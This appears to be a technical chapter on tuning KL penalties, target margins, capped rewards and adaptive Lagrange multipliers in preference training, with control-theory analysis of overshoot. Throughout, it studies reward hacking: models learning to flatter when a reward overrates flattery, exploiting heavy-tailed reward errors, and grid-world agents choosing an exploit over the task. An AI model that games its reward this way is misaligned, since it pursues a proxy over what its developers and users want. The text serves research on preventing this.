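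The amount of drift also mattered for quality in the style tasks, where raters judged only style and the team relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses. This makes β more comparable between reward models, but the share of the score that comes from any one behaviour can still vary.

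For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and let the software adjust β:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\;0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t), \qquad K = 0.1$$

The first formula expresses the error as a fraction of the target and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second raises β when the model has drifted further than the target and lowers it when the model has drifted less. Because of the limit, β never changes by more than 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

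One of their experiments used a target of 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The table shows five updates with that target and a starting β of 0.1. The KL measurements in the table are invented.

| Update | KL divergence | Relative error | After clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.0980 |
| 2 | 6.0 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0960 |
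| 4 | 9.6 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.0980 |
| 5 | 8.8 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.0989 |

At the third update the divergence is exactly on target, so the controller leaves β unchanged. But β is now 4% lower than at the start, and the model is still changing, so the divergence passes 8 before the controller begins to raise β again.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space, which is a little misleading because it applies integral control. Each update adds roughly 0.1e to log β, so log β is a running total, or integral, of past errors. Like the integral-only thermostat, the loop can settle only at its setpoint, but it can also overshoot because it meets all three conditions for underdamping.

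A rough calculation shows when it would oscillate. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference model, the optimal model for a given β has a KL divergence of 1/(2β²), which is 8 nats at β = 0.25. Suppose the model closes a fraction a of the gap to that optimum (measured in logarithms) at every update. For small errors, the loop is then a second-order system with damping ratio

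$$\zeta = \sqrt{\frac{a}{8K}}$$

With K = 0.1, a model that closes 20% of the gap per update has a damping ratio of 0.5 and overshoots a small change in the KL target by about 16%. A model that closes 5% has a damping ratio of 0.25 and overshoots by about 44%, so slower models need a smaller K to limit overshoot.

The start of a run is a harder case because the KL divergence begins at zero, far below its target. Suppose the initial β is right, and the model takes 100 updates to get within 20% of the target. By then the controller has cut β to 13% of its initial value. Raising β back takes about another 100 updates, and the KL divergence stays well above the target throughout. Control engineers call this windup. Clipping makes windup milder, since without it β could at first fall by 10% per update instead of 2%.

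### PID control of β in 2026

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, needed a controller for much the same reason as the GPT-2 team. They wanted to compare language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and a fixed coefficient produces different KL divergences at different sizes. They set a KL target of 0.15 for every model and adapted the PID method that Stooke and colleagues had developed for safety limits.

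The proportional gain is 5, the integral gain 0.01 and the derivative gain 50. If the KL divergence is 0.02 too high, the proportional term immediately contributes 0.1 to the coefficient. The integral term would need 500 updates at the same error to contribute as much, and the reinforcement learning stage lasted about 500 updates at most. The accumulated error therefore has little effect in this loop, which probably helps explain why the loop behaves well.

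The derivative term needed more care because the KL divergence of a single batch is a noisy estimate. Hollinsworth and colleagues smooth the rate of change over roughly the last hundred updates, then set it to zero if it is negative, so that the term can strengthen the penalty but never weaken it. If the software discarded the negative values before smoothing, random fluctuations around a constant KL divergence would average to a positive rate of change, and the penalty would grow even though the divergence was not rising.

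They also keep the coefficient from falling below 0.05, which stops it from collapsing to zero whenever the divergence dips under the target and limits windup at the start. Above that floor, the controller adjusts the coefficient rapidly when the divergence fluctuates. They report stable tracking "without oscillation or overshoot". In a typical run with a 70-billion-parameter model, the divergence stayed close to 0.15.

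Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses a PID rule to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition. The target is again 0.15, here averaged over tokens, with an allowed corridor from 0.10 to 0.20:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,\big[\,1 + 0.30\,e_t + 0.05\,I_t + 0.10\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\,\big]$$

I_t is the accumulated error. The software limits it to between −5 and 5 to prevent windup, keeps β between 0.001 and 100, and smooths the KL measurements before using them. The software also leaves out the last term for the first 100 steps, when a sudden jump in the error could disrupt the controller. Zhou chose the gains so that the divergence would rise to its target in under 200 steps and overshoot by less than 10%, which allows a peak of about 0.165 if the divergence starts from zero.

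This training method is unusual in having an explicit limit on overshoot. Because the rule multiplies β instead of setting it directly, the effect of each term accumulates, and the terms don't act as their names suggest. The proportional term (0.30) accumulates in log β and works as integral control, as in the 2019 rule. The derivative term (0.10) works as proportional control. The integral term (0.05) accumulates an error that is already summed, which tends to make a loop less stable. No term responds to how fast the error changes, as a true derivative term would. Zhou states that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than purely proportional updates, but a developer who uses the same gains in a controller that sets β directly should not expect the same behaviour.

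In a later stage, the model kept learning from unlabelled test questions. The median divergence was 0.16 and the 95th percentile was 0.19, so the divergence mostly stayed inside the corridor. Without the safeguards, it rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed.

### Adjusting β within DPO

DPO also has a β, and several methods vary it during training. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best value depends on how much the two responses in a comparison differ in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% when the responses were similar, but a higher β helped when the difference was large. Wu and colleagues first tried setting β separately for each comparison, according to how strongly the current model already favours the preferred response. That made training unstable, so they settled on one value per batch.

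In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) did get a separate β for each comparison to work. Their method estimates what the model would do if β were slightly higher or lower. If either change would separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly, the method uses that value for the comparison. The estimate reuses numbers that DPO already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The method did better on chatbot benchmarks than the batch-level method.

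Both methods use feedback, but neither has a target for KL divergence or for any behaviour. They are designed to get more out of each comparison, so if the data contains too much flattery, the model could learn to flatter from fewer comparisons.

### Equal drift, unequal flattery

The PID controllers show that developers can hold KL divergence near a chosen value. How tightly does that hold a particular behaviour? If a model's flattery rate moves from p₀ to p, its KL divergence from the reference model must be at least

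$$p\,\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

and it is exactly this much if nothing else about the responses changes. Starting from 10%, a move to 30% costs about 0.15 nats per response. A move to 45% costs 0.41, and a move to 94% costs 1.96. Flattering every user every time costs only 2.3 nats.

Models with the same KL divergence can flatter at different rates. At 0.15 nats, one model might have changed only by flattering more, and now flatter 30% of the time. Another might have learned to use more bullet points and still flatter 10% of the time. A third might have stopped flattering, which accounts for 0.105 nats, and changed in other ways too. At 2.3 nats or more, any rate of flattery is possible, and the 2019 experiment had a target of 8 nats.

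A low enough limit has the benefit of capping every behaviour at once. But Zhou's 0.15 is an average per token, which adds up to about 30 nats over a 200-token response. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a related result for models that learn from majority votes on their own answers. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, training can collapse the few tokens of the final answer with little penalty, while leaving the reasoning before it almost unchanged. Flattery can also take only a few tokens, as in "You're right".

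Zhou's experiments include a small example of how similar drift can produce different results. Zhou tuned four versions of the training reward to reach about the same KL divergence. The resulting accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other, but on a measure of how coherently the model chained its tools, the three alternative versions achieved only 31%, 36% and 54% of the main version's gain.

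This is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues that the penalty acted like early stopping, with quality depending only on KL divergence. Their runs compared penalty strengths using the same reward model, so the models were pushed in much the same direction. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, but it provides little information about the direction when the rewards differ.

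### A limit on damage from a wrong reward

The most common defence of the KL penalty is that it keeps the model close to responses the reward model can score reliably. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accept this but call the penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage a wrong reward can do but doesn't correct the reward, so they argue that the model is still maximizing the wrong thing within a smaller region.

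One proposed alternative to the KL penalty corrects the reward by adding a bonus for responses that score highly but that the model rarely produces. The bonus is meant to protect against errors in the scores. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that the correction works better than a penalty would.

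*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in some cases the KL penalty gives no protection against errors in the reward. Whether this happens depends on how common extreme errors are. For example, the reference model might produce a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model might mistakenly score it at 1,000. A trained model that produces this response once in a thousand times gains about 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, training can reach any average reward this way without improving quality, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

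Adjusting β to hit a KL target would not help, and Kwa and colleagues discuss this case. With the divergence held fixed, a model can still increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may sacrifice ordinary quality to do so. They think quality would then probably be no better than the reference model's.

Their measurements make this less alarming for now. They tested two public reward models. The smaller model's scores looked light-tailed on random token strings. The larger model's scores looked light-tailed on text written by a language model but were ambiguous on random strings. When they searched for strings with unusually high scores, the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent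 of quality, loosening the penalty makes quality rise without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and they say it seems not to hold in practice. For example, a reward model that consistently overrates flattery by a moderate amount can make the policy flatter more, even if its errors are not heavy-tailed.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reason without relying on tails. They study training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response and sometimes accepts a wrong one. Their argument compares two worlds in which the checker accepts the same responses, but the correct ones in the first are the errors in the second. Training produces identical records in both, so any adjustment based on those records that reduces errors in the first world also reduces correct responses in the second. A KL penalty uses only the model and the checker's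 verdicts, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct responses.

The argument carries over to preference training fairly directly. If the reward model scores sincere warmth and flattery alike, a controller that uses only the reward and the KL divergence cannot reduce flattery while preserving warmth. It needs a separate measurement of flattery. Moya and colleagues obtained the equivalent measurement in their setting by checking some accepted responses for correctness, which allowed training to reduce errors and produce more correct responses at the same time.

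### Training without the penalty

Some developers have stopped using a KL penalty, mostly when training models in mathematical reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite two 2025 projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO. The DAPO team argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. *CARE-RFT* (2026) explains that the penalty can hinder this because it grows without limit on tokens to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, and new ways of reasoning may need such tokens. In its experiments, models trained without the penalty improved more on a mathematics benchmark but were less factually accurate and less well calibrated than models trained with it.

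This is weaker evidence against the penalty in preference training. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Such checkers make mistakes, but they don't usually become less reliable as the model's style changes, whereas learned reward models often do. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes the argument for dropping the penalty in reasoning training, but calls the penalty a key ingredient when the reward comes from human preferences. According to Lambert, most implementations of preference training still used one in 2026.

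The penalty also protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Lambert describes experiments in which KL divergence on a new task explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks. So KL divergence can be a good measure of general damage, though it measures flattery poorly.

Even so, a KL penalty may only delay failure if the reward keeps favoring the wrong behavior. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to write code by rewarding their own certainty instead of correct programs. Over time the responses became shorter and less varied. Adding a KL penalty delayed this collapse but did not prevent it.

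## Training toward a target instead of a maximum

A KL target controls how far a model moves but doesn't set the amount of any one behaviour. Some training methods set a target for something closer to the behaviour, such as the gap between preferred and rejected responses, or the reward itself. Training can stop increasing that quantity once it reaches the target, and some of these methods also reduce it when it goes too far.

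### A target margin

DPO has no such target. Its loss depends on a margin h, which measures how much more training has favoured the preferred response y_w than the rejected response y_l:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same margin with a different loss:

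$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows. The IPO loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2τ), where τ is IPO's KL coefficient. Training pushes h in the direction that lowers the loss, with a strength equal to the negative slope:

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{dh} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad -\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}}{dh} = 2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - h\right)$$

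The table below shows the pushes when β = τ = 0.1, which makes IPO's target margin 5. Only the signs and the pattern down each column matter, because the losses have different scales.

| Margin h | DPO push | IPO push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 0.044 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | −10 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −90 |

DPO always pushes the margin upward, although the push weakens as the margin grows. IPO gives the margin a setpoint by pushing it up when it is below the target and down when it is above, with no push at the target itself.

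The number 1/(2τ) follows from what IPO maximizes, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes as the probability that the model's response beats one from a fixed comparison model, minus τ times the KL divergence. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the comparison model writes each half the time, and raters always prefer the first. If a response compared with itself wins half the time, the first response wins 3/4 of its comparisons and the second wins 1/4. The optimal model raises the log-odds of the first response by the difference between these win rates, 1/2, divided by τ, which is 1/(2τ).

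Under DPO, the same unanimous raters imply an infinite difference in reward, which drives the rejected response's probability to zero for any value of β. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, whereas a preference probability cannot exceed 1. DPO and IPO differ less when raters disagree. If 70% of them prefer the first response and β = τ = 0.1, DPO settles at a margin of about 8.5 and IPO at 2. But a typical dataset contains each comparison only once, which has the same effect on the loss as unanimous raters.

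*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open how overoptimization would show up without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues showed one form of it in a small synthetic problem, where DPO tended to overfit and IPO could avoid overfitting.

### Why a target margin is not a target behaviour

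IPO measures its margin from the reference model, so the result depends on that model's probabilities, as it does with a fixed KL coefficient. A margin of 5 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 148. If there are only two possible responses, this raises the preferred response's probability from 10% to 94%, or from 1% to 60%.

Reaching the margin doesn't guarantee that the model prefers the better response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. If the reference model makes the worse response about 3,000 times as likely as the better one, a model trained to a margin of 5 has zero loss but still makes the worse response about 20 times as likely.

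The margin also doesn't measure changes to responses outside the comparison. The preferred response can become 20 times less likely while the rejected one becomes 3,000 times less likely. This meets the target of 5, and the lost probability goes to responses that no rater has seen.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tested whether wider margins make better models. The researchers trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third loss, with six settings of each, and used a reward model to compare their responses to 433 prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Wider margins did not reliably improve the win probability. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, very wide margins coincided with a decline in win probability after 1,000 steps, about halfway through training, especially for DPO and IPO. IPO therefore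 does not prevent overoptimization if the developer sets the target margin too high.

### Capped and saturating rewards

Reinforcement learning can also use a bounded objective. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score r with the probability, according to the reward model, that the response would beat one from the reference model:

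$$r_{\mathrm{shaped}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The shaped reward is the sigmoid of the difference between a response's raw score and a reference response's raw score, averaged over up to ten reference responses. IPO maximizes nearly the same quantity. The shaped reward starts near 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. One more point of raw score adds 0.23 to the shaped reward when a response only matches the reference, but 0.004 when it is already 5 points ahead.

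In their main experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples, then compared its responses with those of the starting model. On a benchmark that corrects for length, the trained model won 70.8% of comparisons with the shaped reward and 0.1% with the raw reward. The shaped reward helps partly by making training more stable, because very large rewards disrupt the critic, the network PPO uses to predict future reward. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic.

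Fu and colleagues tested one method that clips each score to within one standard deviation of the running average. The resulting model won no comparisons, probably because the average rises during training and raises the limit with it. A fixed ceiling, which counted any score above 5 as 5, did reduce the damage.

A saturating reward still has no setpoint. Its slope stays positive, so it works like a gain that shrinks as the score rises, and only the KL penalty pulls the model back. That penalty was weak in the main experiment. The shaped reward can rise by at most 0.5 on average, which at a KL coefficient of 0.005 is enough to offset the penalty for 100 nats of divergence. Moving from 10% flattery to 100% requires only 2.3 nats. Fu and colleagues report that shaping did little to improve the best checkpoint's quality and mainly sustained quality for longer.

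A cap on the total score also leaves each part of it uncapped. A response can score 5 points above the reference by being accurate or by flattering the user, and the shaped reward is the same in both cases. If the developer scores behaviours separately, training can reduce the weight of each one as it nears its maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how saturated the reward is. With γ = 2, a reward at 90% saturation keeps 1% of its weight and one at 50% keeps 25%. This shifts training toward other goals, but the weight never becomes negative, so it cannot reverse an overshoot.

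In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether small agents would exploit a capped reward. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, they earned up to 0.75 per episode for relieving built-up "needs", such as seeing new views. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs instantly. With this action, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Finishing the task gave a reward of more than 0.75 on every layout Metoyer checked, so the agents that failed to learn it were not maximizing their reward. The setting is very different from language models, but it shows that training can favour an exploit over the intended behaviour even when a cap limits the exploit's reward.

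### Stopping each reward at its proxy point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues set targets for the rewards themselves. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the words of a generated line match those of the real next line, allowing for synonyms. The second, the intent reward, is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

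Moskovitz and colleagues replaced human ratings with an average of three measures of overlap with the real text and three measures of variety. They chose these measures because the average rose and then fell as either reward increased, and they state that they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether training can stop at a known peak, but not how often real preferences have one.

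Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks the proxy point. To find it, they trained on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. The evaluation score peaked and then fell in both runs, but the two peaks were not the best pair of targets. The two rewards are correlated, so training on METEOR also changes the intent score, and each run covers only one path through the possible pairs of scores. The best pair may lie on neither path, so they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores across both rewards and took its highest point. Their main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Thresholds that allowed for the correlation gave better results than thresholds chosen separately.

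### Four ways to use a threshold

They then compared four methods. Three use a Lagrange multiplier for each reward. These three differ in what they maximize and in whether a threshold is a minimum, a maximum or an exact value.

| Method | Main goal | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Hit the thresholds | Equal to its threshold |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At least its threshold |
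| All-PPO | Maximize the combined reward | At most its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Equal to its threshold |

PPO-SAT needs no multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest subtracting the squared distance between each reward and its threshold, with fixed weights. An individual intent score is always 0 or 1, so with a threshold of 0.48, the penalty is 0.230 for a score of 0 and 0.270 for a score of 1. If the software applies the penalty to individual responses, a model that never matches the intent is therefore penalised slightly less than one that sometimes does. A developer who wants some behaviour in 48% of responses has to compare the average score with the target.

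The other three methods do compare averages. In μ-PPO, a multiplier can push a reward up but never down. Once a reward passes its minimum, only the pull toward the original model can lower it, and training on the other reward may keep raising it. ξ-PPO allows negative multipliers, so it can also push a reward down. It combines the goals as

$$A = (2 - w_1 - w_2)\,A_{\mathrm{KL}} + w_1 A_{\mathrm{METEOR}} + w_2 A_{\mathrm{intent}}, \qquad w_i = \tanh \xi_i$$

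Each A is an advantage, which measures how much better a choice is for that goal than the model's average choice. A weight w rises toward 1 while its reward is below the threshold and falls toward −1 while the reward is above it. ξ-PPO therefore treats the threshold as a setpoint and pushes the reward toward it from either side.

At the optimum, ξ-PPO produces a familiar kind of model. Staying as close as possible to the reference model while holding the average rewards at fixed values gives

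$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,\lambda_1 r_1(x,y) + \lambda_2 r_2(x,y)}$$

With one reward, this is the solution of ordinary KL-penalized training with a coefficient of 1/λ. Training toward a target produces the same family of models, but the software finds the coefficient that gives the desired reward. With two rewards, it also finds their relative weights. The chatbot from the earlier example, which settled at 8 for warmth when its developer wanted 5, could now settle at 5 if warmth is one of the rewards.

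### Results with GPT-2

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores over 128,000 training steps, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. The margin was modest, as the curves of all the methods lie between roughly 0.58 and 0.70. The comparison included ordinary PPO with a KL target of 0.5, and it was reasonably fair: Moskovitz and colleagues chose the reward weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs each, the same number they used to find the proxy points.

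The rewards mostly behaved as the constraints required. ξ-PPO approximately hit both thresholds, and All-PPO stayed below them. μ-PPO reached both, but its intent reward kept rising past the threshold, which may explain why it finished slightly behind. Here, an exact target worked slightly better than a minimum. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when both were trained three times as long.

All-PPO did worse than the other two methods that use multipliers. Its goal pushes the rewards up while its constraints hold them down, and in one run that Moskovitz and colleagues plotted, the multipliers and rewards swung widely. Averaging over five runs can hide these swings. They add that the swings are worse when a threshold is in the middle of a reward's range, where a developer who wants a moderate amount of something would set it.

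The results also depended on accurate thresholds. When Moskovitz and colleagues set both thresholds 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they set both 10% higher, the model overoptimized, because under the formula, while both rewards are below their thresholds, their weights stay near 1 and the weight on staying close to the original model drops to almost zero.

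### Tests with learned reward models

METEOR and the intent classifier are much simpler than a reward model trained on preferences. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried ξ-PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with one learned proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold reward peaked in each run, and used the most conservative of those points as the threshold. They also replaced tanh with clipping because tanh had made the multiplier adjust too slowly.

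The controller held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Response length also varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested. The run had probably not settled on a single solution, because if it had, the gold reward would have been stable. It could keep moving between models with similar proxy rewards but different gold rewards.

Measurements from the same work help explain how that can happen. For responses made up of tokens that were plausible given the reward model's training data, one proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons. For other responses it agreed on only 58%, and such responses became more common as PPO training went on. Dai and colleagues were promoting their own method and may have tuned ξ-PPO less carefully, but the problem they identify doesn't depend on tuning, because a reward target controls quality only as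 long as a given reward keeps corresponding to the same quality.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, chose a threshold without any gold measurements. Using about 74,000 stored comparisons, they maximized estimated safety subject to a minimum for estimated helpfulness. Their policy only chose between two existing responses to each prompt. They calculated the average helpfulness of the reference policy, −0.887, and of a policy that always chooses the response with the higher helpfulness score, and set the minimum 70% of the way from the first to the second, at −0.647.

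A single multiplier was enough to reach the 70% threshold. Average helpfulness ended at −0.648 on the training prompts and −0.629 on the test prompts, while the safety score on the training prompts rose from −1.900 to −1.603. The reward models that guided the optimization also produced all of these scores, so the result shows that the method can reach a threshold but not that 70% is a good one. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that it is not "an externally calibrated welfare floor".

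They also offer a cautious version, which raises the minimum by the possible error in the estimated reward. If their assumptions hold, true average helpfulness then meets the original minimum with high probability, though helpfulness on individual prompts can still fall below it. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends constraints to IPO, so a developer could combine a target margin with a limit on something else.

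### The cost of finding the target

The proxy reward keeps rising past the proxy point, so finding that point requires gold measurements from runs that go beyond it. Moskovitz and colleagues consider some access to the true objective unavoidable, and suggest that a well-funded developer could occasionally pause training and ask people to rate the model.

They reduced the number of runs by searching for the thresholds during training. The search starts with three pairs of thresholds. ξ-PPO moves the model to each pair in turn, and the software records the evaluation score. The standard Nelder–Mead procedure then replaces the worst pair, usually by trying a point on the opposite side of the other two. The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten ordinary runs, and the final model performed well. One search stopped at a local peak, while another found the highest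 point on the fitted surface. However, the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the starting pairs may already have included a decent one.

Developers also have to find the target again whenever the scale or quality of the reward changes. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a retrained reward model might add 1 to every score and still rank all responses as before. A threshold of 3 would then stop training where a threshold of 2 used to. Latham and Moharrami point out that measuring the threshold relative to the reference model's average avoids this problem. Even a relative threshold has to be reset if the new reward model is more accurate, since Gao and colleagues found that better reward models move the peak further out. New prompts or an additional correlated reward can also move the peak.

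Human ratings would make each search expensive. If the developer wants the difference to be twice the standard error, distinguishing a 53% win rate from 50% takes about 1,100 comparisons. Measuring ten runs at ten points each would take about 110,000 comparisons, more than three times the number of prompts that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

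## Oscillation when a penalty weight adapts during training

Once a developer has chosen a limit for a behaviour, or a proxy point for a reward, the training software can enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that adapts during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such training can oscillate. This loop meets all three conditions for underdamping, and researchers have measured its overshoot.

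Stooke and colleagues identified the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, with the multiplier as the control input and the cost limit as the setpoint. They experimented on simulated robots, not language models, but the same equations apply to a limit on flattery.

### Where the oscillation comes from

Let e be the flattery rate minus its limit, in percentage points. Suppose the reward pushes flattery upward at speed p when it is at the limit, and the push weakens by a for every point above that. The multiplier λ pushes flattery down and grows with the violation:

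$$e' = p - a\,e - \lambda, \qquad \lambda' = \alpha\, e$$

Each equation is first-order. Differentiating the first one and substituting the second gives a second-order equation:

$$e'' + a\,e' + \alpha\, e = 0, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\alpha}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{a}{2\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

The damping term, ae′, comes from the training objective, for example because extra flattery earns less and less reward or because the KL penalty grows as the model drifts. The multiplier update adds no damping. If every extra point of flattery earns the same reward and there is no KL penalty, a is zero and flattery oscillates around its limit indefinitely. Stooke and colleagues, building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, give the general version for many parameters. In the general version, the damping is the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint.

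In an example with invented numbers, the limit on flattery is 10%, the upward push at the limit is 0.1 percentage points per step, and a = 0.02. The multiplier is zero when flattery first crosses the limit. With α = 0.0025, the damping ratio is 0.2. Flattery peaks at 11.5% after 28 steps, returns to 10% at step 64 and then falls to 9.2%.

The multiplier λ keeps rising while flattery is above the 10% limit, so it peaks at step 64, when flattery has fallen back to the limit. λ is then 0.153, although 0.1 would be enough to hold flattery steady, and the excess pushes flattery below the limit. The 53% overshoot in λ matches the standard formula for a damping ratio of 0.2.

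Without damping, the multiplier lags the cost by exactly a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, because the integral of a sine wave is the same wave a quarter of a cycle later. Damping changes the lag slightly. Stooke and colleagues saw the 90-degree shift in a training run with a four-legged robot, where the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout.

### What the proportional and derivative terms add

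A proportional term makes part of the penalty depend on the current violation:

$$\lambda = K_P\, e + \alpha \int e\,dt \quad\Rightarrow\quad e'' + (a + K_P)\,e' + \alpha\, e = 0$$

K_P adds directly to the damping. The proportional part of the penalty starts to fall as soon as flattery does, whereas the integral part keeps growing until flattery drops to the limit. The table compares three settings in the same example.

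| α | K_P | Damping ratio | Highest flattery | Lowest flattery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.7% | 9.6% |
| 0.0025 | 0 | 0.2 | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.0025 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 10.7% | 10% |

Even at the last setting, flattery exceeds the limit by 0.7 points. A damping ratio of 1 rules out overshoot only for a system that starts from rest, and here flattery is still rising at its full rate when it reaches the limit, with no penalty yet in place.

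A derivative term can act before flattery reaches the limit. With K_D = 1, flattery in the example would reach the limit at half the speed it would without the term. But the term behaves like extra mass, turning e″ into (1 + K_D)e″, which weakens the damping and the pull toward the limit. Stooke and colleagues caution that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

Their full update uses the measured cost J, its limit d and the previous measurement J_prev:

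$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + J - d)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(J - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\; J - J_{\mathrm{prev}})\big)$$

K_I corresponds to α. The derivative term responds only to increases, as in the KL controller that Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted from this method. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier could otherwise cause destructively large updates.

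### Results with simulated robots

They tested the update in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so reward and safety conflict. With the ordinary multiplier, cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the environments.

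In one task with the four-legged robot, the ordinary multiplier with K_I = 0.01 produced oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped them at all four limits while keeping reward high. In another task, with a cost limit of 50, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of noise for K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1. A developer could therefore be wrong about K_I by a factor of several hundred and still get a usable run. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training for every K_I below 0.1.

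The experiments also complicate the usual advice to lower the gain. As Stooke and colleagues raised K_I without a proportional term, the oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared. This is partly because a higher gain, although it lowers the damping ratio, stops the initial rise sooner, as the first two rows of the table show. Raising the gain also reduced the reward. At K_I = 0.1, noise in the cost measurements made the multiplier swing between its extremes, and the robot learned less of its task.

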